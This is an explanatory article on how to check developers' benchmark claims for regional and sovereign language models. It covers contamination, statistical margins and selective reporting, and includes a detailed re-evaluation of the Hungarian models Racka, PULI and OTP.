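# Checking developers' benchmark claims for regional and sovereign language models

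## What a benchmark score claims, and how it can mislead

A sovereign language model is one that a state or national institution builds or sponsors, or that its makers promote as a country's own. Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write, translate and answer questions. American and Chinese companies make the leading ones, and English has dominated much of the training. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts English at roughly 92 to 95% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3. Other countries have responded with their own models. In July 2026, Portugal launched Amália, an open-source model for European Portuguese (Jungco, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, 2026).

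Chae and colleagues found no accepted definition of a sovereign model in academic papers, policy reports, industry memos or interviews, so they proposed three defining features: a domestic developer, usually with public money or a place in a national AI plan; training data from local sources; and a presentation as the national alternative to the big English-centred models. "Regional model" is a looser term for any model that a developer trains or adapts for one language or part of the world. Developers adapt many of these from an existing model, called the base model. For example, Meta's Llama 3 is the base model for both Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and AI Sweden's Nordic model. Training a base model further on a large body of text, here in the target language, is usually called continued pretraining.

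The evidence that a regional or sovereign language model works is usually its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. A regional benchmark tests a model in one language, or on the knowledge and culture of one country or region. Very often the score is self-reported, meaning that the developer ran the test and published the result.

### Why the scores matter

Benchmark scores can influence public funding and contracts. India's ₹10,372 crore IndiaAI Mission (about 104 billion rupees) has approved 20 models from 12 startups. In November 2026, officials said the government would probably press for wider use of domestic models, especially in defence and aerospace, and might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). One official added that some domestic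 models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier models. The article cites no test for that figure, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. For example, a model that scores 72 out of 100 where the leader scores 90 has 80% of the leader's score but makes nearly three times as many errors.

Reputations depend on scores too. Many scores appear on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by their results on the same tests. Yang and Chen (2026) note in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that leaderboard positions influence deployment, funding and research agendas.

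Much of the spending rests on an assumption that a home-grown model knows its own country best. Chae and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil-service exams, using between 100 and 227 questions per language. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6% on the Korean questions, against 71.7% for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o beat the Thai-specialised Typhoon by nearly 27 points. But Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led on the Chinese questions, with 85.3% to GPT-4o's 81.7%. These results count against the assumption, though not decisively. The Typhoon version tested has only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-4o was a commercial flagship. The questions also came from material that anyone could find online, so any of the models might have been trained on them.

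### How a score is made

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, is among the simplest benchmarks. For each question, the evaluator sends the model a text, called a prompt, that contains the question, four lettered answers and an instruction on how to reply. A scoring program searches the model's response for a letter and awards one point if the letter is right and none if it is wrong. The score is the average over all the questions.

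Each of those steps leaves room for choice. The research group Epoch AI found that four public software packages that run this test each use different wording. Two of the four tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the average score of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, ranged from 74% to 80% when the group tried different prompts and temperatures. The spread was not statistically significant on 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

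Larger differences came from how models were hosted and accessed. Someone has to host a downloadable model before others can test it, and some hosting companies returned empty or truncated answers, or errors that counted as wrong answers. One host did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one test of AI agents, depending on which programming interface carried the requests. When answers are free text, a second language model, called a model judge, often marks them, and the choice of judge can also change the score.

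The evaluation settings are the prompt, sampling, reasoning mode and scoring rule, and a score reported without them is hard to compare with any other. Standards for reporting these settings are still new. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft for comment in early 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

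### Five questions to put to a score

A published score can go wrong in several separate ways, and five questions cover most of them.

1. Can the number be reproduced? A replication is a new measurement of a published score by people who did not build the model. It takes the test questions, the evaluation settings and access to the model, and one missing piece, such as an unpublished prompt, can be enough to prevent it.

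2. Was the comparison fair? A developer can widen its lead without improving its own model, by switching off a rival's reasoning mode or by choosing a rival that has since had a successor. Guidance for outside evaluators from a network of ten governments and public bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for identical marking in every case. Prompts may differ between models where the aim is to find the best that each can do.

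3. Had the model seen the questions? If test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. A related worry is benchmark-targeted training, which means training chosen to raise the score on a known test, with or without its actual questions.

4. Does the test measure what it says? An exam on Korean history tests recall of facts, and a model can pass it while writing stilted Korean. A machine-translated question may have no correct answer left. The International Network asks evaluators to define in advance the ability they want to measure and then to justify the test as a measure of it.

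5. Does the score belong to the model named? A regional model inherits most of what its base model could already do, so a high score may be largely the base model's achievement. The version that earned the score may also differ from the version that the public can use.

A benchmark score can pass one check and still fail another. A model that has memorised a test will get the same high score whenever anyone reruns it, so replicating the score isn't evidence against contamination. An uncontaminated, reproducible score may still come from a test full of mistakes.

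### Contamination and small languages

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The simplest kind is a verbatim copy of the test. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Bloomz, a multilingual model that had the translation test FLORES-200 in its training data, with a Llama model that did not. Because Bloomz had memorised the correct sentences in a target language, its scores were also inflated when it translated into that language from languages it had never seen paired with it.

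Contamination can also occur when the training data contains a test question in different words, which a search for the exact wording misses. Rewording the test afterwards does not reliably correct for verbatim leaks either. When Tan and colleagues paraphrased the source sentences, Bloomz often still produced the memorised translations, though replacing the names of people and places consistently lowered its score.

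A leak is even harder to detect when the benchmark has been translated. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) trained four open-weight models (models anyone can download) on growing amounts of benchmark material in Arabic, then tested them on the English originals. All four scored higher than before on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Leakage from English into other languages matters more for regional models, because many regional tests are translations of famous English ones whose originals are all over the web. Earlier research found that models trained on an English test also had inflated scores on its translations.

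In the last kind, the training data contains the encyclopedia article, textbook or news story that the question writer used, but not the test question itself. Whether this spoils a score depends on the test. A quiz on facts from an encyclopedia may still be fair, because reading one is a legitimate way to learn them. A score for translation, reading comprehension or transcription is more likely to be spoiled, because the model is tested on the passage itself.

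Scarce text makes all of this more likely. In a small language, the available writing comes from a few sources, so the people who collect training data and the people who write tests tend to use the same pages. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, when they used language models to correct speech-recognition output in West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. The public Frisian test, Common Voice, takes its sentences mainly from public sources such as Wikipedia. So they recorded a second test from text that could not have been in any model's training data: 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the purpose.

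At its best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cut the word error rate from 13.5% to 8.9% on the public test and from 21.1% to 13.8% on the private one, a reduction of about a third in both. The suspicion was reasonable but wrong in this case, and checking it required new text, four speakers and a recording laboratory.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. At the level of individual languages, 56% of the datasets were translations from English. To see how common leaks are in practice, the review checked nine datasets against seven open-weight models. It flagged a model in a given language when the model did significantly better on the original wording than on paraphrases, a possible sign of a leak. Among the older tests, the check flagged 67.9%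 of model–language pairs on PAWS-X, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 45.5% on the school-mathematics test MGSM, and 21.0% on AfriMGSM, its counterpart for African languages. Among the newer tests, it flagged 1.7% on Global MMLU, 1.0% on INCLUDE and none on MILU, a test in Indian languages. A check at this significance level should flag up to 5% of clean pairs by accident, so the results for the newer tests show no sign of a leak.

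Earlier studies had flagged all seven models they tested on FLORES, while this check flagged 1.2% of pairs, presumably because the older methods looked for overlapping text and the newer one for an advantage in performance. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that their check relies on another language model to write the paraphrases, and that such models write worse in small languages. A low rate in those languages may therefore reflect a weak check rather than an uncontaminated test.

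A leak also matters more in those languages because many of them appear in only one dataset, and if that dataset has leaked, no other evidence remains. Of the 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 that the review examined, 87% included no contamination analysis. One precaution is a hidden test set, whose questions neither the public nor developers can see, so nobody can train a model on them.

### What a small test can resolve

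Even a clean test gives an uncertain answer if it is short. Suppose a model answers 70% of 300 questions correctly. Those 300 are a sample of all the questions that the test's writers could have asked, and a different 300 would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual statistics for this. When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

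SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. Here that gives √(0.7 × 0.3/300) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 5 points. The model's score on an endless supply of such questions could plausibly be 65%, or 75%.

Comparing two models is harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose that each model answers its own separate sample of questions, that the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and that a real difference should show up 80% of the time (its "power", in statistical language). The number of questions each model must answer is then

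n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the true gap between the models. For two models near 70% and a gap of 2 points, n comes to roughly 8,200. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculation of this kind. Its documentation cites an earlier finding that test sets of standard size are too small for many of the differences that published papers call significant.

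The evaluator needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and their results are compared question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the comparison. If the models disagree on a fraction d of the questions, d replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula, apart from a tiny correction. Models that disagree on 10% of questions need about 2,000 to show a 2-point gap. Two models whose mistakes were independent would disagree on 42% at this level of accuracy, and would again need 8,200. Miller describes the gain from pairing as free, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as general practice. Pairing requires each model's result on every question, not just a table of averages.

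For models that score around 70%, the formulas give these margins, in percentage points:

| Questions | 95% interval for one score | Smallest gap detectable, separate samples | Smallest gap detectable, same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| 300 | ±5.2 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 8,200 | ±1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

By this measure, the 16-point gap between GPT-4o and HyperClovaX on the Korean questions is too large to be luck, even on a test of 100 questions. Qwen2-72B's lead on the Chinese questions is between four and eight questions, which is within the margin of error.

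Many multilingual tests also repeat one set of problems in several languages, and the translations are not independent evidence. MGSM's 2,500 questions, for example, are 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points for MGSM, which rose to 1.62 once he allowed for the repetition. He suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 independent questions. NIST has since published a more elaborate statistical method for stating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, and lists buyers of AI systems among those who should find it relevant.

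Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a well-known public ranking, and found that the score gap lacked statistical support in 391 of them.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Random error favours the developer when it tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result. Developers have many versions to choose from, since every change in the training data or the length of training produces another. If a developer tests ten versions on 300 questions each, and all ten have a true score of 70%, their scores will scatter around 70% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will be about 74%, which is 4 points above the true score purely by chance.

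Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release, on a platform where users vote between two models' answers. In the 300-question example, choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would add a little over 5 points on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from such votes. Choosing the best of 20 private versions raised a model family's rating about 50 points above its true value of 1,200.

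Four points is nevertheless close to a worst case for ten versions, because the calculation treats their errors as independent. Sibling versions get many of the same questions wrong, so shared luck moves all ten scores up or down together and the developer gains less by picking the best one. If the scores correlate at ρ, the expected bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 among five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects that way. In the 300-question example, those correlations would reduce the bonus to about 3 points and a little over 1 point, respectively.

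An outsider normally knows neither the correlation nor the number of versions, but can expose the problem by testing the published version on new questions. Rerunning it on the same questions won't work, because the lucky match between that version and those questions will still be there.

### GPQA scores from the leading laboratories

There is some direct evidence on whether the largest developers' self-reported scores can be reproduced. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with the results of its own runs for eight models, each from a different developer and all released between 2023 and 2025.

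| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
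| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. The largest gap is 2.8 points, and none of the gaps is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

That seems fair for large exaggerations. Smaller ones could have gone undetected, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were too high, and the average overstatement across all seven was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of the seven would be too high about one time in sixteen, so this result is only a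 hint of exaggeration.

The comparison shows whether outsiders can reproduce a score, but not whether the models had seen the questions. Epoch AI used the same public questions as the developers, so any leak would have raised both scores alike. The comparison also covers only one test, GPQA Diamond, which is unusually easy to check because it is in English, has only 198 questions, needs no human marker and can be run with several public software packages. Somebody would probably notice if a laboratory added ten points to its score on this test, but an inflated score is much less likely to be noticed when the developer of a model for a language with 400,000 speakers reports on a test it wrote itself.

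## Hungary: three national models tested again

Hungary has three home-grown families of language models, OTP, PULI and Racka, and the developers of each published their own test results. In September 2026, four researchers at Eötvös Loránd University's Research Centre for Linguistics in Budapest checked these results in *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026). They tested PULI and Racka again, but outsiders cannot run OTP's models, so they reviewed the published methods behind them.

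### The models and their developers' claims

In 2021 the Hungarian government agreed to provide about half the funding for a supercomputer on which OTP Bank would build a Hungarian language model, according to VentureBeat's *Hungarian gov teams up with Eastern European bank to develop AI supercomputer* (2021). The project trained two models from scratch on Hungarian and English text, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The larger model took four months to train. The developers compared the models with competing systems, partly on three tests they had made themselves.

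The PULI models come from the same institute as the re-evaluation. *ChatPULI* (Yang, Bánfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two chat models: ChatPULI, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and PULI Trio-Q Chat, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Both went through continued pretraining on nearly 8 billion words of Hungarian, mixed with English and, for Trio-Q, Chinese. The developers then tuned them on example questions and conversations. They reported large improvements over earlier PULI models on Hungarian tests, but they did not test Llama or Qwen, so their results could not show whether the adaptation had made either model better at Hungarian.

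*Racka* (Csibi, Gortka and colleagues, 2026) describes how ELTE's humanities and informatics faculties built Racka-4B from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that can write out its working before it answers. They trained it on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 44% of them Hungarian and the rest English, German and computer code. They also replaced 32,000 entries in its vocabulary with Hungarian ones. Hungarian text now takes 47% fewer tokens, so the model writes it faster, and the re-evaluation does not contradict this gain.

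Csibi and colleagues said that Racka was, as far as they knew, the first Hungarian reasoning model, and described its overall performance as "slightly higher" than its base model's. Their paper won a Best Paper award at Hungary's computational linguistics conference in January 2026 (ELTE, *Our researchers win Best Paper for presenting the Racka model*, 2026).

### How the settings hid a gap

One part of Racka's evaluation used Hungarian translations of five English tests. ARC consists of school science questions, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K of mathematical word problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify how a passage continues, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Csibi and colleagues reported an average of 45.4 for Racka and 45.3 for Qwen3-4B. The unrounded scores in ELTE's *Racka-4B Model Card* average 45.40 and 45.37.

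On four of the five tests, neither model wrote an answer. The software took the question and worked out how likely the model was to continue it with each of the answer options. This likelihood is a sum over the tokens of the option:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

If the four options scored −4, −6, −7 and −9, the software recorded the first as the model's choice because its score was the highest. This is a common way to test models not yet trained to follow instructions, but it gives models trained to reason, such as Qwen3-4B, no chance to do so.

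Osváth and colleagues let the models reason and write out their answers, used the sampling settings that Qwen's documentation recommends, and averaged five runs. The table compares the two evaluations. Where Csibi and colleagues scored a test in two ways, it shows plain accuracy, except for GSM8K, where it shows the score from the more lenient reading of the answer.

| Test, in Hungarian | Qwen3-4B, original | Racka-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, retest | Racka-4B, retest | Qwen3-4B's lead in the retest |
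|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 32.0 | 34.5 | 88.12 | 74.33 | 13.79 |
| MMLU | 54.3 | 53.8 | 71.53 | 54.76 | 16.77 |
| HellaSwag | 33.7 | 36.6 | 57.40 | 40.99 | 16.41 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.8 | 36.4 | 56.52 | 41.60 | 14.92 |
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 53.3 | 81.56 | 64.66 | 16.90 |
| Average | 42.9 | 42.9 | 71.03 | 55.27 | 15.76 |

On the retest, Qwen3-4B averages (88.12 + 71.53 + 57.40 + 56.52 + 81.56)/5 = 71.03 and Racka averages (74.33 + 54.76 + 40.99 + 41.60 + 64.66)/5 = 55.27, so the base model leads by 15.76 points. The original averages of 45.3 and 45.4 covered nine scores because four tests counted twice, but the two models also tie when each test counts once. The retest gaps of 14 to 17 points on all five tests are too large to be chance, even if each test had only 300 questions.

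The new settings, which allowed the models to reason, raised Qwen3-4B by 28 points and Racka by 12. The two had been about equal without reasoning, but Qwen3-4B was far better with it. There were two signs of this in the original results. Qwen3-4B led by nearly 10 points on GSM8K, the only test on which the models wrote out their answers, though small leads for Racka on three other tests cancelled this out in the average. The highest average of all, 48.1, went to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no instruction or reasoning training.

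Osváth and colleagues changed several settings at once, so the table does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Another of their experiments comes closer. They ran the version of MMLU in HuGME, a set of tests for Hungarian that their institute developed, with reasoning off and then on, changing only the sampling values along with it. Racka led Qwen3-4B by 41.99 to 37.08 with reasoning off, but Qwen3-4B led by 70.67 to 34.10 with it on.

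Racka's score fell by nearly 8 points when it was allowed to reason, which seems to be largely because it often failed to finish. Osváth and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens and treated unfinished reasoning as an empty response. On this test, Racka failed to finish reasoning about 997 times per run, compared with 315 for Qwen3-4B.

These results do not show that the original figures were wrong. The retest used different settings, so it was not a strict replication, and Csibi and colleagues stated that they had used the software's defaults. But the conclusion that Racka performs slightly better than its base model does not hold when people use the two models as reasoning models.

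### What Racka did gain

Csibi and colleagues also used two sets of tests written for Hungarian. One was HuLU, which Ligeti-Nagy, Ferenczi and colleagues (2024) modelled on the English collections GLUE and SuperGLUE. Its tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive. Csibi and colleagues trained each model further on each task and averaged several runs. Racka's accuracy was 75.1%, against 71.1% for Qwen3-4B and 72.9% for a PULI model with twice as many parameters.

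Nearly all of Racka's lead over its base model comes from one task, HuCoPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or consequence of a sentence. Racka scored 79.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 55.9%. On the other five tasks, they averaged 74.1% and 74.2%. Osváth and colleagues suspect that the Racka team had to rewrite the program for HuCoPA, because the usual one relies on a component that works only with an older type of model. The Racka team mentions a modified script but doesn't describe the changes, which makes the result hard to reproduce. The gain may still be genuine, because the PULI model scored 93.6% on the same task, which suggests that Hungarian training helps.

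Racka's HuLU scores also come from the public validation questions. The official HuLU leaderboard uses a separate hidden test set, so its scores aren't comparable with Racka's.

The other Hungarian collection, *OpenHuEval* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), tests knowledge and use of Hungarian with material that includes proverbs, fill-in-the-blank exercises and real questions from Hungarian users. Racka scored 33.9 overall, Qwen3-4B 33.4 and PULI 32.5. Csibi and colleagues had switched reasoning off for the tasks where it caused trouble. They wanted to use temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so that others could reproduce the results, but small reasoning models tend to get stuck in loops at that setting. Qwen's documentation warns against it for this reason. The team could instead have averaged several runs at a higher temperature, as Osváth and colleagues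 did for most of the tasks, with reasoning on. In their tests, Racka trailed by an average of 3.6 points on the seven scores that measure accuracy.

The PULI model in this comparison had no chat tuning, which matters greatly for answering users' questions. It scored 17.8 on that task, while ChatPULI scored 65.9 in the retest. The settings differed, but a score anywhere near 65.9 would have put PULI ahead of Racka overall. The Racka team may not have had access to a chat-tuned version, because the PULI paper announces the release of only the versions without chat tuning.

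Some of the best evidence for Racka comes from the institute that criticised it. The institute's HuGME leaderboard, *Benchmark Results*, includes a test of Hungarian culture, covering subjects from folk traditions and literature to sport and television. Racka scored 36.1 on it, nearly twice Qwen3-4B's 19.4 and above the 31.4 of Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. A PULI chat model scored 41.5. The September paper does not include this test, but it reports other HuGME results in which Racka beat its base model on spelling (97.8 to 94.1) and grammatical acceptability (98.4 to 85.6), with reasoning on in both cases.

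Racka's training may have taught it Hungarian and facts about Hungary but damaged its ability to reason, which would explain these results. The five translated tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, using questions in Hungarian. They were also translated by machine and not checked by hand, and such tests are known to contain errors, for instance in Icelandic. The 15.76-point gap is more important for someone who wants a model to solve problems in Hungarian, while the culture test is more relevant for someone who wants a small model that knows Hungarian literature.

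Csibi and colleagues left out other international models, writing that in their experience these "tend to perform lower than models trained in Hungary". They gave no measurements, and the general statement was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 73.3 on the culture test, about twice Racka's score. It isn't a fair rival for Racka, though, because it is a commercial model that nobody could run on a single small server.

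### Test questions in the training data

Yang and colleagues state in the PULI paper that 7,344 of the 44,626 Hungarian examples used for chat tuning, about one in six, came from HuLU. They then tested the models on HuLU and reported that ChatPULI did better than the version without chat tuning, "likely because it had already encountered some examples" from the benchmark.

How serious this is depends on which examples the developers used. HuLU has separate training, validation and test questions, and the first group is meant for training models. The PULI paper doesn't say which group the 7,344 came from, or whether the developers reworded them. Even if all were training questions, the models had been trained on the tasks. In HuRTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reports ChatPULI's 86.8% on HuRTE as a "zero-shot" score, a term for results without any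 examples of the task. That label is misleading for a model tuned on examples from the same collection.

ChatPULI scored 12 points higher than the previous PULI model on HuRTE and 9 points higher on HuSST, a test of sentiment. Part of each gain may come from training on more examples from the HuLU benchmark. Yang and colleagues write that they "increased" these examples to 7,344, so the previous model had presumably trained on fewer.

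The OTP evidence is weaker. According to Osváth and colleagues, the developers made two of their three tests from their own training corpus, using forum comments for a sentiment test and tagged news articles for a topic test. The OTP paper does not report whether the developers removed those documents from the training data. If they didn't, the models had already trained on the test material. Even if they did, the models had a smaller advantage from training on other text from the same sources, whose style and subjects may have been new to competing models.

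OTP's evaluation also included an "integrity" task on which every model scored exactly 27.5, so the task cannot be used to tell which model is better. One possible explanation is that all the models gave the same answer to every question.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts by running the models, because OTP has released neither the weights (the models' parameters) nor a public service for using the models. Csibi and colleagues couldn't include them in their comparison either, even though four of Racka's developers also co-wrote the OTP paper. SKB's *OTP Group selects SambaNova Systems to build Europe's fastest AI supercomputer* (2021), which announced the project, promised that the computer would be a "national AI resource" for the public sector, industry and universities. That promise covered only the computer, so OTP hasn't broken it by keeping the weights private, but nobody else can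 check the scores from a project that received substantial public funding.

### The adaptation that worked

PULI Trio-Q Chat scored higher than its base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on four of the five translated tests, and averaged 57.5 against the base model's 52.8. Most of the gain came from ARC, where it scored almost 15 points higher. Its lead on TruthfulQA was within the variation between runs, and it scored 1.6 points lower on GSM8K.

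It also scored higher than its base model on seven of the eight OpenHuEval measures. It scored 76.2 against the base model's 48.9 when explaining proverbs in its own words, and 69.0 against 47.7 when answering users' questions. On three of the eight measures, it had the highest score of the six models tested. Continued pretraining can therefore make a model better in Hungarian.

ChatPULI had much the same Hungarian training but did less well. It scored below Llama 3.1 8B on four of the five translated tests, with an average of 49.6 against 54.8, though it scored higher than Llama on proverbs, Hungarian facts and users' questions. Osváth and colleagues cannot say why the two models' results differ so much, because none of the three projects ran experiments to separate the effects of the base model, the training text and the chat tuning.

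They suggest one such experiment for PULI, which is to give the base model the chat tuning without the continued pretraining. Judging by their names, two entries on the HuGME leaderboard appear to offer that comparison. On HuGME's version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.2. A version labelled "sft" (supervised fine-tuning, the usual term for this kind of tuning) scored 50.3, and a PULI Trio-Q version with the same label scored 58.1. On those figures, about two-thirds of the gain came from the Hungarian pretraining. For the Llama pair, judging by the equivalent scores, pretraining seems to have added little.

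PULI Trio-Q Chat, the better PULI model, averaged 13.5 points below Qwen3-4B on the translated tests. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.0 with about half as many parameters and no Hungarian adaptation, though it is newer and reasons before answering. PULI Trio-Q Chat still did better on proverbs and on users' questions. The result is awkward for a national project, because an adapted model can outperform its base model and still fall behind the next free release.

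### Loss of general ability

Training a model on new text can weaken abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To measure this, Osváth and colleagues ran each base model and its Hungarian adaptation on five English tests and C-Eval, a Chinese exam test.

| Test | Qwen3-4B → Racka-4B | Llama 3.1 8B → ChatPULI | Qwen2.5 7B → PULI Trio-Q Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 82.9 → 59.7 | 68.5 → 65.2 | 75.5 → 73.4 |
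| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 77.5 → 58.1 | 52.7 → 46.3 | 79.2 → 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 51.4 → 28.3 | 28.8 → 28.1 | 34.5 → 28.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.3 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 46.4 | 88.6 → 82.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 → 56.7 | 73.9 → 48.4 | 71.4 → 53.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 92.0 → 29.9 | 57.8 → 12.0 | 71.2 → 37.7 |

Every adapted model scored lower than its base model on every test. The largest losses were in writing code, where Racka lost 62 points even though 11% of its training data was code. ChatPULI's tiny loss on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that it kept Llama's abilities, because Llama already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Outside testers found a similar loss of general ability in LatamGPT, a Latin American model.

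Csibi and colleagues had taken precautions. They kept English, German and code in the training mix, and they used a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are thin matrices with only r columns and r rows respectively. Racka's developers set r to 64 and α to 128, and trained about an eighth as many numbers as the base model contains. They expected the frozen weights to protect what the base model knew. But the adapted model always runs with the addition included, so its behaviour can change a great deal even though W does not. The study that the team cited for LoRA's protective effect had found only that it forgets less than full training does. In that study, the adapted models still fell below the original on most measures.

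Osváth and colleagues write that none of the three projects assessed forgetting. This is slightly overstated for Racka, because Csibi and colleagues tracked how well the model predicted unseen text in all three languages and code, partly to detect forgetting. But that measures only how well a model continues ordinary text, not whether it can still follow instructions or reason. Qwen3-4B had learned those skills in later stages of training, and Racka's training on raw text did nothing to maintain them.

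For the same reason, the damage may be partly reversible. PULI Trio-Q's base model scored 48.5 on HuGME's version of MMLU. The score fell to 4.7 after continued pretraining, then rose to 59.6 after chat tuning. Racka has had no chat tuning, so its scores come from the same stage as PULI Trio-Q's 4.7.

### Was the retest fair to Racka?

Racka's developers could object that the retest used an unfinished model. The model's name stands for a Hungarian phrase whose last word means "foundation model". In their paper, the developers leave chat tuning to future work, and they warn in the model card that Racka is not aligned and is unsafe for end users. Low scores for following prompts or avoiding toxic language are therefore unsurprising and don't contradict anything they promised.

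The developers did advertise reasoning. The paper presents Racka as a reasoning model that can chat in Hungarian, and the team's poster, ELTE's *RACKA* (2026), describes a reasoning mode and a chat mode, with both abilities retained "in part" from the base model. Osváth and colleagues therefore had good reason to test the claim.

The settings are open to more serious criticism. The limit of 8,192 tokens cut off Racka far more often than Qwen3-4B. In OpenHuEval, 1,013 of Racka's 1,154 answers to users' questions were cut off before the reasoning ended, which mostly explains its score of 13.9. Csibi and colleagues had measured 57.2 on the same task with reasoning off. Racka also reasons in English, which its new vocabulary splits into 23% more tokens than its base model's vocabulary does, so the same limit leaves it less room.

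The sample code on Racka's model card allows 32,768 tokens and adds penalties for repetition, which might have prevented some of the loops. Osváth and colleagues used Qwen's recommended values for both models, without a repetition penalty, although they did apply one to the Llama and PULI models. The card is inconsistent, since it also says Racka's reasoning works with "the original Qwen settings". The reviewers say they could not afford a limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The whole evaluation cost $675.76. They estimate that training Racka would have cost about €20,500 at the supercomputer's commercial rates.

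A higher limit would probably narrow the 15.76-point gap but is unlikely to close it, because Qwen3-4B led by nearly 10 points on GSM8K in the Racka team's own evaluation, which the limit did not affect.

HuGME's results for Racka are the least reliable part of the retest. The September paper gives it 9.0 for avoiding toxic language with reasoning on and 60.6 with reasoning off, while the institute's own leaderboard gives it 97. For faithfulness to a source text, the corresponding figures are 41.6, 73.0 and 97. Qwen3-4B's scores on both measures are nearly the same in the paper and on the leaderboard. Racka's gap probably comes from how failed answers were handled. An empty answer contains nothing toxic, so it can earn full marks, but Osváth and colleagues filtered such answers out. If so, 9.0 means that Racka rarely produced a usable answer, not that it was usually offensive. According to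 HuGME's *Modules*, GPT-4 grades both measures, which is another possible source of error.

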